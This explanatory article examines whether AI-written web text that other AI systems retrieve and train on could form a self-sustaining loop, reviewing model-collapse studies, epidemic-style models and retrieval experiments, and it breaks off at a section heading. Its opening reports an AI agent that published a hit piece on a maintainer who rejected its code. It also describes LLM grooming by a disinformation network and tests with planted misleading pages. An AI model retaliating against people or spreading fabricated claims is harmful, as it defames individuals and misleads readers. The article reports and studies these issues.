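# AI-generated content that other AI systems consume: when the feedback loop in the public record becomes self-sustaining

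## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI systems now write a substantial part of the text on the public web, and other AI systems search that text, cite it and act on it. This suggests a feedback loop in which one system uses another's output as evidence, then produces output that other systems use the same way. Some researchers argue that such a loop can shrink the human share of public information, and that past some point it might continue without new human input.

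In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a reply that the blog jmason.ie quotes at length, Shambaugh wrote that a person who found the post would probably be confused but would, he hoped, ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He then asked, "What would another agent searching the internet think?" He imagined a future employer's HR department asking ChatGPT to review his application, and the chatbot reporting that he was a prejudiced hypocrite.

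In that scenario, the damage is limited to one bad report to one employer. A loop forms only if the report, or something written from it, goes online where another system can find it.

### How a page reaches a language model

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a model also holds a great deal of information about the world in its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which users can retrieve by asking questions. A published page can get into a model's answers by two routes.

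The slow route is training. A crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, copies the page. The developer adds the copy to the next model's training data, and some months later that model is released, with parameters that the page may have slightly affected. The page is one of billions in the training data, and usually nothing in the model's answers identifies it as a source.

The fast route is retrieval, which happens while the user waits. The system turns the user's question into a search query, a ranking program orders the matching pages, and the top few go into the model's input with the question. The model writes its answer from that material. AI search is a service that does this with web pages and answers in its own words, usually with citations. The model doesn't need retraining, so a page published in the morning can shape an answer that evening if the search index has picked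 it up.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as searching, writing and publishing, with little human direction. Marchal and colleagues at Google use the narrower term "epistemic AI agent" for a system that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and whose actions change the information around it. They define it by what it does and leave open whether it can have justified beliefs. The word "rely" should also be defined by what a system does. A system relies on a text when the text changes its answer or its next action, whatever happens inside the system.

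In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of automated visitors to websites: a personal agent that fetches a page for one user, a search crawler that builds an index, a training crawler that collects text for a developer, and a malicious bot. They argue that many sites block them all because the web has no standard way to tell them apart. This affects the feedback loop because blocking removes human-written pages from what AI systems can find. Shambaugh mentioned in a follow-up post that his blog blocked AI scrapers, so an agent looking into the dispute could not have read his side there.

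In the retrieval loop, AI text passes through search into new answers and new pages without any retraining. In the training loop, AI text becomes training data for later models. Researchers have studied the training loop for longer, mostly under the name "model collapse", which is the loss of quality and variety in models that learn from other models' output. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, coined the term "retrieval collapse" for the search equivalent. It begins when AI text crowds other sources out of the results, and it gets worse when poor or malicious text follows. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, treat both as risks but call retrieval collapse less established. They also label their diagram of an information environment that degrades itself as a hypothesis and give no estimates to support it.

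### Four links and five premises

In this argument, the public record is published, findable text that people or machines treat as evidence. It includes web pages, news, code repositories, encyclopedias, scientific papers and court documents. AI text is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. Some large counts of AI text also include human writing with AI edits, so their figures are higher.

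The loop has four links: an AI system writes a text, another AI system finds it, that second system relies on it, and the second system's output enters the record. A full turn passes through all four links and ends in new AI text that AI systems can find again. In a hypothetical example from Marchal and colleagues, an agent assigned to report on market sentiment collects social media posts, including a fictional story about a company's coming collapse. The agent reports the story as news, and other AI systems take in the report and spread it further. The agent's report starts the turn, and the systems that find it, rely on it and republish it complete the turn. A later search would then bring up several reports that look independent but all come from the same fictional story.

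The general argument rests on five premises.

1. AI text is cheap. A system can write and publish a page for a small fraction of what a person's time would cost.
2. Machines read the public record, through search and through training.
3. They rely on what they find there, AI text included.
4. Their output returns to the record in a form that other machines can find.
5. Human writing does not grow as fast as AI writing.

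All five claims are empirical, but some are more secure than others. Few people would dispute that the content is cheap to produce. After the agent's operator came forward, Shambaugh described the kind of personal defamation he had faced as "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". Machines also read the public record, because AI search works that way, though how much they read has to be measured.

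Reliance is less certain, because a system can retrieve a text without using it. In one test, Yu and colleagues added deliberately misleading AI-generated documents to a search pool. With a standard keyword-based ranker, those documents made up about 19% of the top ten results but only 0.5% of what the answering model cited.

The premise that AI output returns to the public record has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading requires only that people paste some chatbot answers into articles or websites, though most answers go to a single user and never become public. But a loop that depends on people stops when they no longer post the output. The strong reading requires agents that publish without being told to, and outsiders can rarely check whether that has happened. The attack on Shambaugh looks like a case of it, but Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the incident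 the same week, pointed out that anyone can easily prompt a bot to behave this way while keeping full control.

Bandara and colleagues give an economic reason to expect human writing to lag. Publishers earn advertising money when people visit their pages. An agent that summarises a page for its user brings no such visit, so publishers lose the money that paid for reporting and research. But the premise is that AI writing grows faster than human writing, and at least one count goes against it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English-language articles held roughly steady from early 2025 through early 2026. A steady share means that the numbers of human and AI articles were changing at about the same rate.

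Even if all five premises are true, it does not follow that the loop can run by itself. That depends on the average number of further AI texts that each AI text leads to while it remains in use. This average is called the reproduction number, R, by analogy with the spread of a disease. If R is 0.5, a thousand texts lead to 500 more, those lead to 250, and the chain dies out at about 2,000 in all unless people add to it. If R is above one, the chain grows without help. All five premises could hold with R at 0.1 if people kept ordering more AI text every year.

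### Share, quality and self-sustaining growth

Discussions of the loop often conflate three claims: that the human share is falling, that quality is falling, and that the loop sustains itself. A self-sustaining loop can continue or grow when people stop adding to it or ordering it. Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false.

Yu and colleagues lowered the human share without creating a feedback loop or making answers less accurate. In their main test, they added fluent, search-optimised AI articles until these made up two thirds of the documents available for each query. AI articles then made up about 80% of the top search results, while answer accuracy stayed at roughly 68 to 70%. The researchers added every document themselves, and the system's answers never went back into the pool.

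The evidence from the live web is similar but more mixed. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. It found that text had become less varied in meaning and more cheerful in tone, but it found no statistically significant evidence that the rise in AI text had lowered factual accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the changes in meaning and tone were the only two of six common hypotheses that were supported. This does not prove that accuracy is unharmed, but it does show that "quality" covers several properties that need not change together.

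Newspapers provide an example of quality falling when humans wrote all the content. Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024) cites the journalist Nick Davies's 2008 book *Flat Earth News*, which described newsrooms where junior staff had to turn out a story every hour, or even every 45 minutes, by rewriting other people's work.

It is easier to imagine a self-sustaining loop with neither of the other effects than to find a real one. Suppose a group of agents maintains technical documentation by reading each other's pages and publishing corrections, with nobody directing them. If their output grew by 5% a year and human writing grew by 10%, the human share would rise. Quality might rise too. Marchal and colleagues list automated fact-checking and continuously updated knowledge bases among the possible benefits of such agents.

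A count of AI pages, however large, is therefore evidence only about AI's share of the public record. To show that the loop sustains itself, a researcher would have to follow AI texts over time and count the new AI texts they lead to.

### Four measures of the human share

The human share depends on what is counted. It can be a share of the texts published, of the texts a search system shows, or of the texts an AI answer cites, or it can be the share of claims that someone can trace back to a human source.

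Three of these correspond to rates that Yu and colleagues define. The pool contamination rate is the AI fraction of all available documents, the exposure contamination rate is the AI fraction of the top ten results, and the citation contamination rate is the AI fraction of the documents the answer cites. Each human share is one minus the corresponding rate. Halfway through their main test, with the keyword-based ranker, the human share was 50% of the documents available, about 32% of those shown and about 23% of those cited. A system amplifies AI text when that text makes up a larger share of what is shown or cited than of what is available. These human shares are upper limits because the researchers treated every page Google returned as an original, and some may already have been AI text.

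Amplification could also favour human text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text most common on poorly connected sites and least common on the web's most central domains, so a search engine that ranks well-connected sites higher might show its users a higher share of human text than the web as a whole contains.

A study of published text can measure the AI share of the stock (all pages online) or of the flow (new pages), and the difference matters. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of all crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, whereas the 35% that Dolezal and colleagues report is for new websites. The AI share of the stock lags behind because old human-written pages stay online. It can also keep rising after the share of the flow has levelled off. If 35% of new pages are AI text every year, the share of the stock rises towards 35% as new pages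 accumulate.

Traceable claims are the hardest to count, and a count of them can differ sharply from the other measures. Yu and colleagues made their search-optimised articles by having a model combine several of the original documents, so the information in them came largely from those originals even where the answers cited mostly AI pages. Conversely, a person who repeats a chatbot's invention in their own article adds to the human share of published texts, but the claim has no human source. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) describes, as its title indicates, another case where the measures differ, in which a body of news can become more varied in content while readers lose the means to check where it came from.

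Readers also can't reliably identify AI-written text by eye. In a survey from the same study, people asked to pick out the AI-written snippet were wrong more often than right, and their most common mistake was to choose the human-written one. Most large counts of AI-written text therefore rely on detection software and are subject to its errors.

### From the dead internet to epistemic recursion

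The suspicion that machines have displaced people online is older than ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) traces the "dead internet theory" to a 2021 post on the forum Agora Road by a user called IlluminatiPirate. The theory reached a wide audience that September through an Atlantic article, *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021), which summarised it as the idea that artificial intelligence had almost entirely taken over the internet. One of Tiffany's examples was a set of Twitter accounts that posted near-identical lines about hating texting and collected tens of thousands of likes.

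The theory contains a conspiracy claim and a measurable one. The conspiracy claim is that the United States government, or some other hidden power, runs the fake internet to manipulate the population. The measurable claim is that automated accounts and automated text make up most of what is online, and researchers can test it without taking a view on who is behind them. By Visokay and colleagues' figures, the measurable claim is still false for web pages, because about three quarters of crawlable pages contain no AI text. Even so, Fortune quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in September 2025 that he had never taken the theory seriously but that there now seemed to be many Twitter accounts run by language models.

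Even without the conspiracy, the theory covers only part of the argument about a loop, because it concerns how much machines produce and click on. Prospect describes an advertising economy in which software generates pages, bot accounts promote them and click farms pose as visitors, whether or not any person ever looks. This circuit of machines differs from the loop because the fake visitors do not use the pages as evidence for anything they write next, and because people set it up to collect money from advertisers. The computer scientist Hal Berghel comes closer to the loop in an article of January 2026. According to a notice from UNLV, his university in Las Vegas, he argues that the theory's core, without the conspiracy, predicted the Pravda network, a disinformation operation that engages in "LLM grooming", the publishing of text so that language models will absorb it. The text is meant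 to affect what those models later write.

In 2026, Bandara and colleagues named this loop "epistemic recursion", in which AI content becomes the input for further AI content, "progressively detaching web knowledge from human ground truth". They distinguish it by scale from model collapse, since it happens across the whole web rather than within a single training pipeline. A drawback of this definition is that it includes the outcome, so anyone who applies the term to AI systems reading AI text has already granted that knowledge is getting worse. The evidence of decline that Bandara and colleagues offer comes from experiments on training, not from measurements of search.

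The proposed remedy is more useful for seeing what "self-sustaining" requires. People would commission AI content, so that each piece starts with a human intention. A web that worked this way could consist almost entirely of AI text and still not be self-sustaining, because it would stop growing when people stopped asking for more.

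## Mathematical models of when such a loop sustains itself

The AI share of the public record can rise because people request more AI text or because existing AI text leads to more of it, and a mathematical model can separate these two causes. Such models can show how strong the four links would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They are not evidence that the links hold on the real web, because they assume the links and calculate what would follow.

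### A minimal model

The following model is an illustration made for this text. It tracks one quantity, A, the number of AI texts in use, meaning texts that AI systems still find and rely on. In each period people order e new AI texts. Each AI text in use leads to r more that nobody ordered. A fraction d of the texts drops out of use, because pages disappear or newer ones displace them in search results. This gives

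A(next) = (1 − d + r)A + e

Suppose A AI-generated texts are in use. In each period, e new ones enter from outside the loop, each text in use leads to r more, and a fraction d of the texts drop out of use. A text then stays in use for 1/d periods on average and leads to R = r/d new texts in total, where R is the reproduction number. When R is below 1, A settles at e/(d − r). When R is above 1, A keeps growing even if e is zero.

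Suppose that e is 100, d is 0.5, and the number of human texts in use stays at 200.

| r | R | AI texts in use | Human share of texts in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | settles at 200 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | settles at 250 | 44% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | settles at 1,000 | 17% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | grows without limit, by 10% a period even when e = 0 | falls towards zero |

When r is 0.4, the human share falls to 17%, but each AI text leads to fewer than one other, so the loop would die out if people stopped ordering texts. The share can also fall that far without a loop. If r is zero and people order 500 texts a period instead of 100, AI texts also settle at 1,000 and the human share is again 17%.

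The two cases would look different if the orders stopped. The number of AI texts would halve every period with r at zero, but with r at 0.4 it would shrink by only 10% a period and take six or seven periods to halve. A loop with R a little below 1 could therefore look self-sustaining for a while.

The model leaves out AI texts derived from human ones, such as summaries of news reports. If each human text led to one AI text every two periods, that would add 100 AI texts a period. With r at 0.4, AI texts would then settle at 2,000 and the human share would be 9%, with R unchanged. The model also holds r constant, but r would probably fall as AI texts multiplied, because texts compete for a limited number of places in search results. It ignores quality and the possibility that people write less as AI text spreads. It treats all texts as equally easy to find, whereas Yu and colleagues found AI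 text over-represented in search results.

The term r counts only texts that no person requested. When a person reads a chatbot's answer and asks for a blog post based on it, the post counts toward e. Most published models do not make this distinction, so their thresholds may not mean the same thing as R = 1 here.

### An archive that people and models both write

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model an archive, such as Wikipedia, that people and language models both write and both learn from. Five quantities change together: the size of the archive (K), its average quality (q, between 0 and 1), the skill of the language model, the skill of people (H), and the volume of questions that people put to the model (Q). The equation for size resembles the minimal model:

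change in K = (human rate × H) + (AI rate × Q × g) − (loss rate × K)

The admission gate, g, is the fraction of AI output that editors or moderators let in, and it rises with the accuracy of that output. In the standard simulations, g is 27% when accuracy is 40%, 50% when accuracy is 50%, and 73% when accuracy is 60%.

The other equations connect quality, skill and demand. Human additions pull the archive's quality towards a fixed level (0.95 in the simulations), and AI additions pull it towards the accuracy of the AI's answers. The language model improves as the archive gets larger and better, and as users give feedback. People learn from both the archive and the model, forget over time, and ask fewer questions as they become more skilled.

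Nettasinghe and Zhao simulated nine combinations of settings. With the human rate at ten times the AI rate (0.5 against 0.05), the archive and human skill both grew more than they did without AI, but quality was slightly lower. With the two rates swapped, archive quality and model skill declined and human skill stalled. In the worst case, people also learned more from the model's answers than from the archive. Human skill then declined, less skilled people asked more questions, and the answers added more poor text to the archive.

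This feedback loop depends on people. AI text enters the archive only in response to their questions, so if the questions stopped, the AI additions would fade out too. Nettasinghe and Zhao also show that the archive in their model cannot grow without limit. In the terms of the minimal model, the AI additions are all orders, and the feedback changes how many orders people place and how good the results are.

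Part of the decline in quality follows from how the model defines the accuracy of AI answers, which is archive quality multiplied by a skill factor that is always below one. AI answers are therefore always worse than the archive's average, and adding them lowers the archive's quality in every scenario. The definition excludes systems that check claims against something outside the archive, for instance by running the code they have written.

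Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that a stricter gate can prevent most of the collapses. In their demonstration, they raise the accuracy threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, but compared with the worst case they also raise the human rate from 0.05 to 0.25 and lower the AI rate from 0.5 to 0.3. Because all three values change, the simulation can't isolate the effect of the gate.

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted only three parameters to data: the human rate, the AI rate and the loss rate. They estimated each on English Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT and the 33 months after. The human rate fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI rate rose from practically zero to 0.96. The calculation uses new pages as a proxy for the growth of the archive, active editors for human skill, and page views for demand for AI answers. It does not identify AI-written pages, so the rates do not measure how much AI text is on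 Wikipedia. They show that the number of new pages followed page views more closely and editor numbers less closely in the later period. Page views are a doubtful proxy for AI use, since a person who asks a chatbot may not visit Wikipedia. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the fit a proof of concept and say that it is not a causal test.

They also apply the model to PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, using settings chosen from published statistics rather than fitted. For PubMed, they derived the AI rate from an estimate that language models had helped with 13.5% of papers in 2024. They then applied a gate so strict that it admits only about 3% of AI output at the highest accuracy the model allows, although the estimate already covered only published papers. That choice accounts for much of the simulated archive's high quality.

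An earlier model, from *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), covers both the retrieval loop and the training loop. It tracks good and bad answers to a question that nobody has written about yet. Copies of these answers move between the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model, and users post some of the answers they receive to the web. In a scenario meant to resemble the present, users reuse ten AI answers and a hundred search results a day on the topic. In a future scenario, those numbers are reversed and users check AI answers less carefully.

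In both scenarios, 60 to 70% of the language model's information on the topic had already passed through an AI answer. But the share of reused answers that were bad was roughly ten times higher in the future scenario than in the present-day one, where it was even lower than in a version with no AI. So heavy recycling did not by itself determine whether answers were good, and how carefully users checked them probably mattered more. All the rates were assumptions, and the daily number of reused AI answers was fixed in advance, so the mathematical model could not show AI text multiplying without people.

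### Contamination as an epidemic

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) defines a reproduction number for the training loop. It models two populations, collections of training text (corpora) and AI models. A corpus or model counts as contaminated when its share of AI text is high enough to lower quality measurably. Contamination spreads from models to corpora, and from corpora to the models that train on them. Cleaning, retraining and retirement reduce it.

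Write b₁ for the monthly rate at which models contaminate corpora and c₁ for the rate at which corpora leave the contaminated state, with b₂ and c₂ for the same rates among models. Wang's reproduction number is then

R₀ = √[(b₁/c₁) × (b₂/c₂)]

R₀ includes a square root because it covers a single step, from corpora to models or from models to corpora. A full cycle takes two steps, so R₀ squared is the number to compare with R. R₀ and its square cross 1 at the same point. Contamination persists when they are above 1 and dies out when they are below it.

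With Wang's baseline rates, b₁/c₁ is 0.216/0.119 and b₂/c₂ is 0.340/0.090. These give an R₀ of 2.62, which amounts to a factor of nearly 7 over a full cycle of the loop. R₀ is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang also drew several thousand combinations of rates from assumed ranges, and 98.2% of them put R₀ above 1. That percentage reflects the ranges chosen, and Wang says that none of these numbers measures the real ecosystem.

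Only the rate b₁ is fitted to data, which consist of six estimates of the AI share of web text. They run from about 5% in January 2023 to about 74% in April 2025, and the last is a projection. Dolezal and colleagues put the share at roughly 35% for new websites in mid-2025. The other rates are rough assumptions. For the corpus-cleaning rate, for example, Wang multiplied the roughly 85% accuracy of AI-text detectors by the share of platforms assumed to use them, 12%.

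The larger problem is that the fit cannot distinguish growth caused by the feedback loop from growth caused by people ordering more AI text, which the minimal model separates. The fit calculates b₁ by adding the monthly growth of AI text to the rate at which corpora leave the contaminated state, so b₁ would be the same if AI text had grown only because people ordered more of it. Wang's equations have no term for orders, and in them only contaminated models can contaminate a corpus. A model trained entirely on human writing therefore adds no contamination, even though everything it writes is also AI text.

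The baseline R₀ of 2.62 is also too high for the data it is based on. Wang estimated b₁ with a shortcut that includes only corpora, which Wang describes as approximate. Solving the equations for corpora and models together, with the same growth and the other rates unchanged, gives an R₀ of about 1.95.

Even above the threshold, contamination in Wang's model levels off because the supply of clean corpora and models is limited. With the baseline rates, it settles at about 11% of corpora and 19% of models contaminated at any one time. In the version Wang prefers, where cleaned corpora and models can become contaminated again, the same rates lead to about 25% and 36%. The minimal model has no supply limit, so an R above 1 there means endless growth.

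### Thresholds for errors and for stability

Two other models have thresholds at 1, but for quantities other than the amount of AI text. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models errors. In the model, people get a fraction μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Errors that pass between people are multiplied by a factor α, which represents resharing, ranking algorithms and anything else that spreads a claim further. People correct or forget a fraction δ of errors in each period. The AI retrains on what people believe, so its errors drift towards theirs.

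Bos and Bosi show that errors die out if and only if one amplification factor is below 1, and they derive the least filtering of AI output that would keep it there. Without filtering, their two basic equations give the condition

(1 − δ) × [α(1 − μ) + μ] < 1

If people correct 10% of errors and get 30% of their information from AI, the left side is 0.96 when α is 1.1 and 1.03 when α is 1.2. A small increase in how much people and platforms magnify errors can push it above 1. But the left side stays below 1 if α is 1 or less, whatever the AI share, or if people get all their information from AI. In these equations, AI passes errors on, and the growth comes from the human side. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that machines alone can sustain a spiral of errors.

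In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) include people in the loop only as a source of data. Each of several AI models has its own real data, and in every round it retrains on that data plus a weighted mixture of what it and the other models generated in the previous round. The weight of the generated data relative to the real data is λ. Wei and colleagues ask whether the models settle down after a small disturbance or drift further away with each round.

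Each model has an amplification factor, an upper limit on how much its retraining can magnify a disturbance in the generated data. Each entry in the matrix D is a model's amplification factor multiplied by the share of generated data it takes from one source. If a disturbance changes from round to round exactly as D specifies, the spectral radius of D is the factor by which each round eventually multiplies it. If the spectral radius is below 1, the system returns to rest.

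A system can be stable even when one model in it magnifies disturbances. Suppose one model has a factor of 1.5, another has 0.4, and each takes generated data only from the other. A disturbance that goes around the pair is multiplied by 0.6, or about 0.77 per step, so it dies out. If the first model starts taking half its generated data from itself, the spectral radius rises to about 1.04 and stability is no longer guaranteed. The system might still be stable, because a spectral radius below 1 is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

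Wei and colleagues also calculate how much the models' outputs can differ. If every model trains on equal parts real and generated data, with the generated half drawn equally from all models, the variance between their outputs is a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. This assumes that each model reproduces its training mixture perfectly. In experiments with four image generators and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a larger share of generated data made the images worse, and denser connections between the models generally made them more alike.

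None of this was fitted to data from the web. Because λ is fixed, real data never shrinks as a share of training. The mathematical model also doesn't track the number of texts. A spectral radius below 1 means that the AI models settle, which could happen while AI text kept multiplying online.

### Model collapse and the reply to it

This work on networks grew out of research on single models that train on their own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguished two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, models lose rare cases. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

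Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations: a finite sample misses some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true pattern however much data it has, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model. The first alone is enough to cause collapse. If a fact appears in one text out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that learns only from that sample cannot pass the fact on, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that, for data that follow a bell curve, variety eventually shrinks to zero when each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous one's output.

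Researchers repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, continuing its training each time on text produced by the previous generation of the model. The models still learned part of the task but became worse at predicting the original Wikipedia text. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that new data replace old data. Human text does not vanish from the web when AI text appears, so they let the data accumulate, with each generation training on the original data plus everything that earlier generations had produced. They compared the two cases mathematically in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If C is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

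- C × n when each generation's data replace the last, a result from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues;
- C × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when data accumulate.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation by just under 1.64. Under accumulation, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

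If the original human data are kept and all later additions are synthetic, the human share of the training data falls to 10% by the tenth generation and 1% by the hundredth, yet the error stays within its limit. The human share can therefore approach zero without quality collapsing. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave each generation a larger but purely synthetic dataset, the error kept rising, though more slowly, so the amount of data is not what prevents collapse.

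The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Small language models got worse under replacement and did as well or better under accumulation. The "real" data in that test were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the result shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote them. Under accumulation, a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules also held steady, but the error of image models still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

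*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two kinds of remedies, keeping old data and regularly adding new real data. Wang tested a version of the second on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by mixing fresh real text into each generation's training data. Wang measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. After seven generations, perplexity was 33.5 with real data only, 35.9 with half synthetic data and 38.6 with three quarters, but 126.9 with synthetic data alone.

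A model that avoids collapse can still lose quality, however. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites Kazdan and colleagues, who found that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. The proof also assumes that the truth stays the same across generations. Old human text can preserve what people knew when they wrote it, but it contains nothing about later events, so accumulation would not replace the missing reports if people stopped reporting on the world.

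### When models learn from other models' output

The classic experiments had each model learn from its own predecessor, but text on the web comes from many different models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) examined what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi model families and concluded that developers usually reuse some old training data and add newly collected web text. In their setup, which copies this pattern, several developers share a public dataset, each also has a private one, and all train on a common pool of text that everyone's models have generated.

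Vu and colleagues specialised two copies of a Llama model with about a billion parameters each, one in science questions and the other in school mathematics. They ran fifteen rounds of training and measured loss, a prediction error for which lower is better. When half the training data was synthetic, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's loss on its own subject stayed within 0.1 of its starting value. With no synthetic data, each model got worse at the other's subject. With only synthetic data, each still improved on the other's subject but got worse at its own, and the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

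AI text can therefore pass human knowledge from one model to another, even when the second model's developer never sees the original data. The prompts for the synthetic text came from the private datasets, so some of the gain may come from real questions included with the generated answers.

The models also became more alike. On the science questions, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half the data was synthetic, and fell slightly when none was. A similarity of 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning. This increase agrees with the averaging effect that Wei and colleagues derived, and it helps explain why mixing sources is weak protection against collapse. When Wang trained GPT-2 on synthetic text alone, using text from five models instead of one reduced the added perplexity only from 87.6 to 85.6. When half the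 data was real, the number of models made no detectable difference.

Vu and colleagues used only synthetic data as new data in their experiments, whereas a real web crawl would also bring in new human text. Their test was harsher than ordinary training in that respect, but they also guaranteed that the original human data stayed available in every mixed run. A developer can do the same by keeping an old dataset. The retrieval loop has no such guarantee, because an old human page helps only if the ranking program still places it among the few results the model reads. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), answers began to narrow when even one retrieved source was written by the same model.

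## Laboratory tests of search over a mix of human and AI text

Researchers study the retrieval loop in the laboratory by building a small search engine over documents whose origin they know. They add AI text, then record which documents the engine returns and which ones the answering model cites. These experiments can test whether AI systems find AI text and rely on it. Some also complete the loop by adding the model's answers to the documents being searched.

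### The retrieval collapse experiment

Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company Naver took 1,000 queries with known answers from MS MARCO, a standard collection for training and testing search systems. For each query, they downloaded ten pages that Google returned. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, write twenty more pages per query, and added these one at a time.

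Two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano, chose the top ten pages. BM25 is a formula that scores a page by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. GPT-5-nano ordered pages by how well their meaning fitted the query. It also wrote an answer from the top ten pages and cited the ones it used. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, checked that answer against the known one.

The table shows the three contamination rates for the main test: the percentage of AI pages among all available pages (pool), among the top ten results (exposure) and among the pages the answer cited (citation). The AI pages in this test imitated content farms, which mass-produce articles to attract search traffic.

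| Ranker | Pool contamination | Exposure contamination | Citation contamination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Language model | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| Language model | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| Language model | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |

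Both rankers gave AI text a larger share of the top results than it had in the pool. When the pool was 33% AI text, each query had only five AI pages, so AI text could fill at most half of the top ten, and it nearly did.

The amplification did not keep growing, however. At the end, BM25 placed about eight of the twenty AI pages and about two of the ten originals in the top ten, so an AI page was roughly twice as likely as an original to appear there. Because the ratio was the same halfway through, the later rise in exposure under BM25 came from the larger number of AI pages, not from a growing advantage for each one.

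Yu and colleagues write that exposure under the language-model ranker stayed "consistently higher" than under BM25. Their table supports this for the middle rounds but not for the last one, when exposure was 79.98% under the language-model ranker and 80.95% under BM25. Under the language-model ranker, the advantage of an AI page over an original fell from about three to one at the halfway point to two to one at the end. The results therefore don't establish that a language model amplifies AI text more than keyword ranking does.

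They also don't show that either ranker favours AI text because a machine wrote it. GPT-5-nano merged original pages and was also told to act as a search-optimisation specialist and work in their distinctive keywords, so the AI pages contained more of the words that raise a BM25 score. GPT-5-mini also rated 67% of the AI pages as correct, against 52% of the originals. A person who merged the same pages and added the same keywords might have produced text that ranked just as well.

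With 1,000 queries, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the small changes in the table may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because accuracy holds up while the sources become less diverse. They inferred this loss of diversity from the AI share and did not measure how varied the pages or answers were. The loss is plausible, though, because all twenty AI pages for a query came from the same ten originals.

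The experiment shows amplification in a single pass, because the AI pages came from original web pages and not from earlier AI answers. Yu and colleagues did not simulate the output re-entering the record, which the self-reinforcing decline they warn about would require.

### Deliberately misleading pages

To test misleading AI pages, Yu and colleagues had a model write clickbait drafts without seeing any original page, then replace names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. GPT-5-mini still rated 38% of these pages as correct. When the misleading pages made up two thirds of the pool, BM25 gave them 19% of the top-ten places, and the language-model ranker gave them 0.09%.

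Yu and colleagues treat the 19% share of misleading pages in BM25's results as a critical weakness. BM25 did let some of these pages through, but it cut their share from 67% in the pool. The answering model cited hardly any of them, so accuracy under BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%, a drop small enough to be chance.

The language-model ranker's near-perfect record does not mean that it recognised false claims. About 48% of the originals failed the same correctness check that 38% of the misleading pages passed, so a ranker that sorted pages by truth would have put some misleading pages above some originals. This ranker almost never did, so it probably responded to something else, perhaps to how little information a page written without sources gave on the topic. A good article with one altered fact might still have ranked highly, but nobody tested that here.

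Another limitation is that Yu and colleagues separately tested the two stages in the theory of retrieval collapse, AI dominance and then pollution. The misleading pages competed only with the ten originals, never with a pool that content-farm pages already dominated, so the results don't show that dominance makes pollution more likely.

### Source bias in rankers

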